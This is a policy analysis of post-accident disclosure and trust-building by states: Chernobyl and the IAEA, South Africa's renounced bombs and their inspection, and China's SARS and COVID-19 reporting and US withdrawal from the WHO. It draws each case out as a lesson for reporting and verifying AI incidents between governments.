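- A state need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, a near miss or a newly discovered design flaw.
- Nuclear weapons are not on the list of covered activities, so reporting an accident with one is voluntary.
- No deadline in hours applies, and the state itself judges whether a release could matter abroad.
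- The IAEA has no power under the convention to inspect the site or check the report.
- A state can opt out of binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins.

The convention therefore dealt with the three days of silence in April, but not with what Soviet engineers had known about the reactor for years.

### The flaw missing from the Soviet account

The control rods of an RBMK reactor had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could at first increase the power in that part of the core.

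Engineers had found this flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none.

Soviet leaders heard about the control rods on July 3, 1986, more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo that inserting them could initially make the void effect worse. According to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), he also passed on a warning from experts that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized". Legasov, who was also there, said that the RBMK's weak spot had been common knowledge for 15 years. Shcherbina's commission still considered the operators' mistakes the main cause, so the delegation's emphasis on them in Vienna matched the commission's own view. But the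 delegation left out the flaw in the rods, even though it described a remedy, a limit on how far operators could withdraw them.

*Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station* lists the Kurchatov Institute and the institute that had designed the reactor among the organizations that supplied material for the Soviet report. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that both institutes shared responsibility for the accident.

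The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, wrote the agency's first report on the accident, INSAG-1, in the week after the meeting. The group relied on Soviet documents and conversations with Soviet experts, and concluded that "a remarkable range of human errors", combined with features of the reactor, had caused the accident. INSAG warned that some details would probably prove wrong. It later acknowledged that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop others.

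Some foreign analysts working from the data released in Vienna could not reproduce the power surge with the void effect alone, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts confirmed the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. The Soviet delegation had left out the flaw but disclosed enough for outsiders to work it out within about a year.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revised INSAG's earlier account using reports by two Soviet commissions. INSAG now thought that inserting the control rods had probably been a decisive factor, and it withdrew or changed several charges against the operators.

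| Operators' action | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
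| Leaving too few control rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was |

The first charge was based on what Soviet experts told INSAG in the week after the meeting. In July, Shcherbina had told the Politburo that a 700-megawatt rule "now" existed, so the experts may have described a new rule as if it had already applied in April.

INSAG-7 still condemned the operators for changing the test on the spot while the reactor was in a condition that the plan had not foreseen. But it called the long failure to correct the control rods "reprehensible" and traced the accident to weak safety practices throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including at its regulator.

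### Was partial candor enough?

Soviet disclosure after Chernobyl was enough, in the short run, for the country to be a respectable participant in nuclear diplomacy. The 1987 admission about the control rods did not reverse this, since nuclear operators from around the world chose to found a joint safety body in Moscow two years later. Nobody can say how INSAG-7 would have affected Soviet standing abroad, because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist 11 months before the report appeared.

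In 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that foreigners knew more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens did. In 1991 Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament, obtained the secret minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group. They showed that by May 12, 1986, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment, though only 345 of them had symptoms of radiation sickness. The papers from August 22, 1986, three days before the Vienna meeting opened, included advice to spread contaminated meat around the country by mixing it into sausages and canned food at one part in ten. Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl had opened the way to so much free expression that the Soviet system could not continue.

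The omission also hurt the plant's staff, who had no part in it. For six years the IAEA's main report accused them of breaking rules that in some cases did not exist.

### Inspection by other operators

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was another attempt to repair trust. The companies and state bodies that run nuclear plants founded it in Moscow on May 15, 1989, with nearly all the operators in 31 countries taking part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. It had regional centers in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. WANO says it was founded because operators had learned that an accident at one plant affects every plant. Its members also wanted to improve the industry's public image.

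WANO borrowed many of its methods from an institute that the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* describes how members share reports of incidents and send experts to review one another's plants. The reviewers can therefore look at near misses and bad habits that the notification convention does not cover. Soviet operators who admitted them continued to expose their plants to outside scrutiny long after the speeches in Vienna.

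Peer review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers come from the industry whose reputation is at stake, and WANO keeps its findings confidential, so a neighboring government cannot use them to judge a plant. The reviews also spread slowly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO expected to have reviewed nearly 40% of its members' sites by the end of 1998, nine years after it was founded.

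### What outsiders could check

Sweden exposed the Soviet silence using only air filters and weather records. A government that hides a large radioactive release can expect its neighbors to find out within days, so it has a reason to report promptly even though the convention has no inspectors. Prompt reports will contain mistakes, and even Sweden's authorities found that complete openness did not always satisfy the public, partly because their figures kept changing. But a government can correct an early mistake more easily than it can explain why it hid a release that other countries detected.

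Finding the flaw in the control rods required Soviet reactor data, not just air filter readings, and foreign analysts with no stake in the design. The fuller account required Soviet investigators who were willing to contradict the designers. An AI accident inside a developer's own computers might leave nothing for other countries to detect, so the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 will depend much more heavily on what each side chooses to report.

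## South Africa: from secret nuclear weapons to a leading role in the non-proliferation treaty

South Africa hid a nuclear weapons program for 19 years and admitted it in 1993, only after destroying the bombs. Yet in 1995, its diplomats drafted much of the compromise that let governments make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanent without a vote.

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

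### Six bombs that lost their purpose

South Africa began secret work on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for mining, and in 1974 its prime minister redirected the work toward weapons, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The first device, finished in 1979, was meant for an underground demonstration. By late 1989 the country had five more, designed to be delivered to a target, and the uranium core for a seventh.

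The government planned to reveal its nuclear bombs, not use them, if a war in southern Africa went badly. It would privately tell the United States or another major power about them, hoping to frighten that power into intervening. It could not count on help otherwise, because much of the world shunned South Africa over apartheid, its system of racial segregation. South Africa had been absent from the IAEA's General Conference since 1979, and a 1987 United Nations report quotes another demand that it open all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

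F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, when the reasons for the bombs were disappearing. Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk later told Parliament that the deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993). *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) also reports a less flattering motive: the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) wanted to join the NPT quickly, partly because it expected the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's liberation movement, to take over the government.

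On February 26, 1990, De Klerk ordered technicians to dismantle the bombs. South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. The last of the melted-down bomb uranium reached the AEC's stores on September 6, ten days before the country's inspection agreement took effect. The treaty did not oblige a new member to reveal past weapons work, and De Klerk's government kept quiet about it.

### How inspectors checked

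South Africa declared its nuclear material in October 1991, and inspections began the next month. Officials let inspectors into every place they asked to see, but did not always explain what was there. At Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, they told the team that a corrugated-metal building was a store and workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports no evidence of nuclear tests at the range. As far as anyone knows, South Africa never tested a device there, but it had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation also told inspectors that an abandoned site near Mossel Bay had been intended for a research reactor. The year after the report, inspectors learned that the reactor could have made plutonium and tritium, which are useful in weapons.

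The inspectors had meanwhile become suspicious of a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal, and the press reported allegations that South Africa was hiding more. De Klerk complained that such stories were hurting the country's nuclear exports. On March 24, 1993, he told Parliament about the six bombs. The next day, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) described this as an attempt to end the scrutiny. Britain's prime minister learned of the bombs only from De Klerk's speech, according to the UK Parliament's *South Africa*.

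De Klerk now invited the IAEA to examine the weapons program itself. The hardest task was to show that South Africa had not kept some bomb material back. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need in concentrated form. An enrichment plant splits its supply into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a large, depleted stream with less. It cannot create or destroy the isotope, so inspectors can check its accounts with a simple balance:

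uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched uranium + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

If someone had secretly removed enriched uranium, the right-hand side would be too small, but measurement errors can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant processed 100 metric tons of uranium and 99 tons came out depleted. If the operators recorded 0.48% uranium-235 in the depleted uranium instead of the true 0.50%, the balance would be about 20 kilograms short, a worrying amount in bomb material, even though nobody had taken anything.

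The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy of this kind in 1992. The AEC blamed poor accounting, saying the plant had no formal program for checking its measurements because depleted uranium was worth little. By September 1993 the team had reviewed the records for particular periods and reduced the discrepancy to a size that ordinary uncertainties could explain.

A government could pass this test by hiding both the uranium it fed in and the bomb material it made. So the team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, using thousands of records of its operation, shutdowns and chemical losses. They found that the declared amount was consistent with this estimate. The rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s.

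The rest of the evidence was uneven:

| What inspectors checked | Evidence they used | What was missing in September 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium in the bombs | Records of transfers between the AEC and Armscor, the state arms company | Nothing reported |
| Natural and depleted uranium in experimental devices | Summary records of what Armscor returned | Records of what it had received |
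| Bomb components | Logbooks, dismantling lists and serial numbers on surviving parts | Dismantling records for the 1979 device and the experimental models |
| A larger plant that made reactor fuel | Uranium-235 balance | An explanation for another discrepancy |

De Klerk created a further gap on March 17, 1993, a week before the speech, when he ordered officials to destroy the program's documents. They finished the day before he spoke. He had a respectable reason, since bomb designs are dangerous to keep, and the IAEA team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings. But the team wanted South Africa to keep the archive records for another three months in case questions came up. De Klerk had appointed a physics professor to confirm that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for and all design information destroyed, but foreign governments had no part in that audit.

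Outsiders also could not fully check De Klerk's claim that no other country had supplied weapons technology or materials. In 1992, the AEC had refused to name the suppliers of some imported uranium or to show inspectors the shipping documents.

The IAEA concluded that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the program, which does not prove that nothing was hidden. In 2004, De Klerk was still answering speculation that South African uranium had reached the black market (Mail & Guardian, *SA nuclear technology was destroyed, says De Klerk*, 2004). Inspectors could reach even this limited conclusion because enriched uranium is hard to make and leaves a trail of feed, waste and records. A copied AI model leaves no such trail, so it would be harder to check that a developer had deleted a dangerous model as promised.

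### The 1995 conference

The NPT required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period or for a series of periods. The United States, Russia and their allies wanted it to be permanent. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, did not, because they would lose a chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. South Africa's first democratic election had brought Mandela to power in 1994, and the country had joined the movement.

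South Africa's diplomats at first opposed extending the treaty permanently. They preferred a series of fixed periods, probably of 15 years, with a vote before each new one. Despite the country's new reputation for openness, they were guarded about this position. They argued for it privately but avoided committing South Africa in public, so that they could later broker a deal. Peter Goosen, who led their work, told foreign colleagues that he favored "perpetual" extension, which sounded much like "indefinite".

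Thabo Mbeki, Mandela's deputy, overruled the diplomats on April 1, 1995, just over two weeks before the conference. Jean du Preez, who was at the meeting, recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that Mbeki considered the treaty too important to risk and called freedom from nuclear annihilation a basic human right. South Africa would back indefinite extension but also propose principles for judging progress. Goosen and du Preez wrote the first draft overnight.

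Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo presented the plan on April 19. It proposed a set of principles and a committee to study how to strengthen the treaty's five-yearly reviews (Nzo, 1995, *Statement by the Foreign Minister of The Republic of South Africa*). The principles would cover inspections, peaceful nuclear technology, cuts in arsenals, a ban on nuclear tests, an end to production of bomb material, nuclear-weapon-free zones and guarantees that nuclear powers would not attack countries without such weapons. Members would renew their commitment to the principles at each review, but a failure to meet them could not end the treaty.

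This would give the nuclear powers a permanent treaty without conditions, and give their critics a standard to hold them to. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, asked the South Africans for a draft, and about 25 delegations negotiated over it. On May 11 the conference adopted without a vote a stronger review process, a set of principles and objectives, and the indefinite extension of the treaty.

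South Africa influenced the terms of the treaty's extension and how many countries could accept them, but it probably did not decide whether the treaty survived. Canada had collected 103 signatures for indefinite extension, and a majority needed about 90. Du Preez doubts that all the signers would have supported it in a public vote, since some had no instructions from their governments. But the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) counts 78 of 116 speakers in favor, and reports that these and other known commitments convinced Dhanapala that a majority existed. Onderco and Van Wyk think extension would probably have passed even if South Africa had opposed it, but after a bitter fight that weakened the treaty.

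American power explains part of the result. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the end of the Cold War let the United States entrench a treaty that many countries considered unjust. President Bill Clinton pressed Mbeki on the treaty in Washington a few weeks before the April meeting. Du Preez sees no evidence that this changed Mbeki's mind, but Onderco and Van Wyk suspect that relations with Washington mattered as well as principle. They also note that the United States lobbied some 70 other countries. American pressure may help explain why South Africa supported permanence, but South Africa itself came up with the idea of attaching principles to it.

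South Africa's prestige as a newcomer was not enough to win over the non-aligned countries. It tried to persuade them just before the conference and failed, although it and Benin did stop them from adopting a common position against indefinite extension. They became more receptive when Nzo offered a text that addressed their complaints, and by then they looked likely to lose a vote.

South Africa used its new position to criticize the nuclear powers. In September 1995 its government condemned a French nuclear test and urged France and China to stop testing (South African Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *South African Government Condemns France's Nuclear Weapons Test*, 1995). In 2000 a group that included South Africa persuaded the nuclear powers to accept 13 steps toward disarmament. But South Africa could not make them keep these promises, which du Preez now describes as relegated to history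 books.

### Renunciation, inspection and a new government

Some rewards came before South Africa admitted to the bombs, which helps to separate the effect of that admission from the effects of earlier changes. South Africa took back its seat at the IAEA's General Conference unopposed in September 1991, and the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions by the time of De Klerk's speech. De Klerk credited these gains to joining the NPT. His political reforms, including Mandela's release in 1990 and the start of talks with the ANC, must have helped too.

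Giving up the bombs was weaker evidence of principle than it looked. The bombs no longer had a military use, they hindered trade and diplomacy, and keeping them would soon have meant handing them to the ANC. Even a government with no interest in disarmament might have destroyed them. Other countries could reasonably conclude that South Africa's interests had changed, which was useful to know, but not that its leaders had become more truthful.

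IAEA inspections let other governments check whether South Africa was telling the truth about giving up its nuclear weapons. Iraq had joined the NPT and then run a secret weapons program, so a signature and a speech were no longer enough proof. Governments could rely on the IAEA's audit whatever they thought of De Klerk, and the inspections continued after he left office. Nzo could therefore speak for the first country to give up its own nuclear weapons without other governments having to take his word for it.

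The change of government contributed most to South Africa's standing to lead. Nzo blamed the bombs on "Apartheid South Africa" and spoke for "Democratic South Africa", although he also claimed credit for their destruction, which De Klerk's government had carried out. The ANC had long-standing ties with non-aligned countries, and Abdul Minty, Nzo's adviser, had campaigned against the apartheid bomb for decades. De Klerk's ministers could have proposed the same principles, but non-aligned governments would probably not have accepted them as brokers. Mandela took office less than a year before the conference, so the effect of his personal prestige cannot be separated from that of the change of government.

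The break with the past was less complete than Nzo's speech suggested. Apartheid-era officials still filled the foreign service, and Goosen had represented South Africa at a meeting on the treaty in 1993, under De Klerk. In *The South African concept on nukes*, Minty (1995) wrote that the new government still had to overcome a legacy of secrecy. A change of leaders was evidently enough for other countries, even though many of the staff remained.

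De Klerk's government is the better example for a government or company that stays in charge after its own failure. De Klerk had known about the bombs as a minister, so he could not blame them on others. He still regained trade and membership in international organizations for his country by giving up the weapons and opening its sites to inspectors. He did not earn a leading role in the treaty, though he might have come closer if he had disclosed the program before suspicion forced him to.

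He could also have delayed more of the destruction until inspectors were present. In July 1993 IAEA inspectors watched South Africa fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete, so they could report first-hand that the shafts were useless, but they had to rely on South Africa's own account of the destruction of the 1979 bomb.

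## Public health records: China after SARS and COVID-19, and the United States after leaving the WHO

A government that discovers a new disease is in much the same position as one that discovers a serious AI accident. It learns of the danger first, and other countries need to know, but telling them would embarrass officials and hurt trade. China has faced this situation twice this century, with SARS and COVID-19, and analysts already cite its conduct as a clue to how it would handle an AI accident. The United States has raised a different doubt by leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency it helped found.

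### SARS and the duty to notify

SARS, a severe, contagious pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The Health Ministry acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths only in February 2003, after the WHO heard rumors of an outbreak and asked about them. The delay broke no international rule, because the health regulations of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong took the virus to a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

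On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said China had the disease under control and Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 patients in one Beijing hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter, but TIME published his account. On April 20 the government raised its count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the city's mayor. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774 before the WHO declared it contained in July.

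China then changed how it reported disease. In 2004 it opened an online network that let hospitals report dangerous infections straight to Beijing. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, China promptly told the WHO and published genetic sequences of the virus.

Other governments seem to have forgiven the concealment well before that. In 2006 they chose China's candidate, Margaret Chan, to head the WHO. Chan had run Hong Kong's health department during SARS, and Hong Kong had been more open than the mainland, so the vote was partly a judgment of her own record. But few governments would have backed her if they had expected China to hide the next outbreak.

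China also accepted the revised International Health Regulations, which WHO members adopted in 2005 and which took effect in 2007. They cover new diseases as well as known ones. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
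- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment and keep sending case counts, laboratory results and details of its response. A single case of SARS, smallpox, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires notification.

The regulations also make the WHO less dependent on the government concerned. It can follow up press reports and rumors, and the government must send it an initial reply or acknowledgment within 24 hours. If the government turns down an offer of help, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows. But it can't enter a country uninvited or punish one that stays silent. The rules are still stricter than the 1986 nuclear convention, which sets no deadline in hours. They are probably also the better model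 for AI incidents, because they require a government to report a suspected threat before it has harmed anyone abroad.

### COVID-19: early warnings and missing data

The new rules met their hardest test at the end of 2019.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan notice clusters of unexplained pneumonia |
| December 31 | The WHO learns of the outbreak from public sources |
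| January 3, 2020 | China gives the WHO its first details, on 44 cases; Wuhan police reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues |
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| January 20 | A senior government adviser confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| January 23 | China locks down Wuhan |
| January 30 | The WHO declares an international emergency |

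*COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO members had requested, credited Chinese doctors with spotting the clusters quickly. But according to Channels TV (2021), the WHO's China office learned of the outbreak from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, while WHO staff elsewhere saw a media report on a disease-alert service. After SARS, China had built a network that let hospitals report cases directly to Beijing. By most accounts, it went largely unused because local health officials wanted to vet the cases first.

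Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later told state television that a local government could release such information only with authorization. He estimated that about five million people had left the city before the lockdown. China had an enormous capacity to contain an outbreak, but could not use it until officials with reasons to withhold the bad news had reported it.

The Independent Panel's interim report found that local and national authorities in China could have applied health measures more forcefully in January 2020, as quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The panel also found that the WHO took too long to declare an emergency, and it called February 2020 a lost month in which many more countries could have acted. China's delay therefore explains only part of the damage, since governments with ample warning also wasted time.

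Chinese science was at its most open in sharing the genome of the COVID-19 virus. Early access to it helped scientists develop a vaccine quickly, as a pharmaceutical industry leader told NPR in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Most of the credit belongs to Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai, which had the sequence by January 5 and released it through an Australian colleague without waiting for official permission. The authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. The closure is better evidence than the release of how China would treat an AI accident.

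### What investigators could not see

International experts went to Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the outbreak began, to study the origin of COVID-19 with Chinese colleagues. They asked for the raw records of 174 early patients but received only summaries. In South Africa, by contrast, nuclear inspectors had worked through thousands of original plant records.

The joint team judged a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, said he did not believe the assessment was extensive enough and asked for fuller data in future (Fortune, 2021). The United States, Japan, Britain and other governments jointly criticized the findings. China rejected the WHO's proposal for a second phase of the investigation that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories.

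Tedros then created a standing group of independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Early in 2023, foreign scientists came across genetic data from a Wuhan market in an international database. Chinese researchers had collected the samples three years earlier, and they withdrew the data after the foreign scientists asked about it. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* urged researchers to make all such data public.

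SAGO's 2025 report found that the available evidence pointed to animals as the source, either bats directly or another species in between. But it could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied three things the WHO had asked for, according to WHO (2025):

- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients
- details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets
- information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

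China's refusal to release the records is weak evidence about where the virus came from. A government that fears blame might withhold the same records to hide a lab leak or because the virus came from a market that its own officials had failed to regulate. The refusal is much better evidence of how China treats outsiders who ask for records after a disaster.

### China's defense of its record

China rejects most of this. In a white paper in June 2020, the government said it had acted openly and responsibly and had updated the WHO regularly from January 3. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side of the Wuhan study, said foreign experts had seen the same data as their Chinese colleagues, but Chinese law barred them from copying some of it. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, attacked the WHO in May 2025, China told the United States to stop "shifting blame onto other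 countries", according to Devex's *US still wants global health cooperation, but not through WHO*.

Patient records are private everywhere, so Liang's argument has some basis. But governments can protect privacy, for example by removing names or letting experts study the records in a secure room, and privacy can't explain the missing information about market animals.

China's claim to have controlled the crisis well is better supported. Until December 2022, it reported fewer than 6,000 COVID-19 deaths, while the United States had more than a million. Even if China's official figure was much too low, lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders clearly kept the virus rare for most of three years, though they caused great hardship for the people who lived under them.

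Then the government abandoned the policy within weeks, before it had vaccinated enough of the elderly, and the virus spread through the country. In early January 2023, the WHO complained that Chinese figures understated the deaths. Ten days later, China announced nearly 60,000 hospital deaths over five weeks. Three years after the outbreak in Wuhan, when the virus was well understood, the government was still slow to release bad news.

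### The United States leaves the WHO

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO. In the order, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), he cited the agency's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its inability to show independence from its members' political influence. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China. The withdrawal order also revoked a 2021 order that President Joe Biden had issued to provide American "leadership on global health and security".

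The withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. The United States had been paying the WHO about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the WHO of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved American lives. In a joint statement published by HHS, they promised that the United States would "continue to lead the world in public health" through direct partnerships with other countries.

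Some of the US complaint about the WHO is fair, since the Independent Panel also found the WHO too slow, and the WHO has never obtained the records it wants from China. But the US departure gave no one new power to obtain them.

How the United States left also raised a question about its credibility. When it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that the country first met its financial obligations for the current year. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reports that the government gave notice but paid no dues for 2024 or 2025, leaving a balance of more than $133 million by the WHO's count. An administration official denied that the country had to pay before leaving. The sum is trivial for a country of that size, and paying it could have shown that the United States keeps to the terms of an agreement even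 when it leaves.

The United States also stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for the next pandemic that WHO members adopted in May 2025. China voted for it, 11 countries abstained and none voted against, according to the American Public Health Association. US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told health ministers by video that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunctions" of the WHO's pandemic response, according to a transcript by American Rhetoric. He invited them to build new institutions with the United States instead.

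The agreement is still incomplete. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a dangerous virus, they will receive vaccines developed from it. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of vaccines produced in a pandemic should go to the WHO, but they oppose making scientists sign contracts before using data about the virus. In November 2026, members again committed to finishing this part by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

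The United States has been signing its own deals, some of which trade health aid for pathogen data. KBIA reported that Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, compared the deals to "termites" in a house that others are still building. The deals are good evidence that the United States kept its bargaining power after leaving the WHO, but poor evidence of its standing, because a country that needs the aid may sign regardless of what it thinks of the United States as a leader.

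In July 2025 the United States also rejected amendments to the health regulations that WHO members had agreed on a year earlier. Kennedy and Rubio called the wording vague, objected to a larger role for the WHO in emergencies, and said the changes risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", according to HHS. They also thought the amendments did too little about Chinese influence and censorship during outbreaks. The department's press release went further, claiming that the WHO would gain the power to order global lockdowns (HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025)). That claim was wrong, because the WHO's recommendations under the regulations are not binding and the amendments did not change that.

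Biden's administration had helped start those negotiations in January 2022, when it proposed amendments that would speed up warnings and make it harder for a government to stall the WHO. Three and a half years later, the next administration rejected the outcome. American membership in the WHO has also been subject to reversals. Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave, Biden retracted the notice in 2021, and Trump gave it again in 2025. Other governments may have been right to discount Biden's commitments even if they believed he was sincere.

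### The measles record

A country eliminates measles when the virus stops spreading continuously within its borders, even if travelers still bring in cases. The United States achieved this in 2000. On November 17, 2026, the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's arm in the Americas, withdrew the country's elimination status. A review commission had found that the same strain had circulated for at least 12 months in the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). Canada had lost its status a year earlier.

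By November 12, 2026, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed 5,412 American measles cases that year, the most since 1991. It had confirmed six deaths, while the states had reported ten, according to The Korea Times' *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026).

Mother Jones' *America's measles elimination status has been revoked* (2026) reported that Kennedy blamed the loss of measles elimination status on the interruption of routine vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic and said he would work to regain it. The timing partly supports him, because nearly all of the fall in kindergartners' vaccination rates since 2019–20 came before his policies could have affected it. About 95% of children need the vaccine to prevent outbreaks, and Associated Press' *US loses its measles-free status* (2026) gives the share of vaccinated kindergartners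 as 95.2% in 2019–20, 92.5% in 2024–25 and 92.4% in 2025–26.

His conduct since then is harder to defend. He has promoted the claim that vaccines are linked to autism, though extensive research has found no link, and he directed the CDC to change its website to reflect this claim. He dismissed all 17 members of an expert committee on vaccines. After Pennsylvania reported two measles deaths in August, he said they "may even have been altogether fabricated", and later conceded that measles had caused one of them.

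The limits on Kennedy's power also matter in judging American honesty. As a cabinet secretary, he could dispute the news from Pennsylvania but not suppress it, whereas Wuhan's mayor needed authorization to release bad news. A county coroner had examined the deaths and published findings, the states kept reporting their own counts, and the CDC kept confirming cases. PAHO's director praised the country's surveillance. The United States also accepted an outside commission's authority to rule against it, and CDC director Erica Schwartz responded that vaccination, not "the measles elimination designation", protects Americans.

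### From epidemics to AI

In an episode of the Trivium China Podcast recorded soon after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discussed what might make Beijing less willing to let Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The answer in the episode was a major security incident. On this view, China's response to COVID-19 suggests that it would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

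Some draw confidence from China's response to COVID-19. During the pandemic, the Chinese government cited its lockdowns and its tracking of millions of residents as proof that it could contain a major crisis, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Lily Kuo writes in The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it off, cutting internet access and detaining those responsible.

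The two readings are compatible, because Schaefer's episode is about whether China would tell other countries about a danger, and the confidence in lockdowns is about whether it could stop one at home. In 2020 China was slow to tell other countries about the virus but, once it acted, very effective at stopping the spread inside its borders. For a safety agreement, willingness to tell others matters more, because the other parties would be relying on China's reports.

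The need for political permission to release bad news is the trait most likely to carry over to AI, because it comes from how China is governed and has little to do with viruses. It appeared in 2003, 2020 and 2022, under two different leaders. The reforms after SARS gave hospitals a better channel for reporting, but local officials still had the same reasons to fear using it. If Downs and Jones are right that reputations carry over where the burdens of compliance have the same source, other governments have reason to expect a similar delay after an AI accident in China.

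China would probably resist inspectors in AI too. An AI investigator would want server logs, training records and interviews with engineers, which are at least as sensitive as market and laboratory records. China could again say that its law requires the data to stay in the country. It might be more accommodating if it had agreed to inspections before anything went wrong, as South Africa had when it joined the non-proliferation treaty. The experts who went to Wuhan had no such agreement, and everyone knew that they might blame China.

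Other features of the epidemics have no good counterpart in AI:

- **Detection from abroad.** Infected travelers soon carried both viruses abroad, so China could not have hidden either outbreak for long. An AI accident, like the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods, may leave nothing for other countries to detect.
- **Witnesses.** Doctors in several Wuhan hospitals saw the patients, and some of them talked. Perhaps a few dozen employees of one company would know about an AI accident.
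- **Containment.** A lockdown works by keeping people at home. It can't recall a model that users in other countries have already downloaded, and even for a virus it came after five million people had left.
- **The value of sharing.** Publishing a genome helps nearly everyone. The details of how an AI system broke into a network might help attackers, so even an honest government would hold some of them back.

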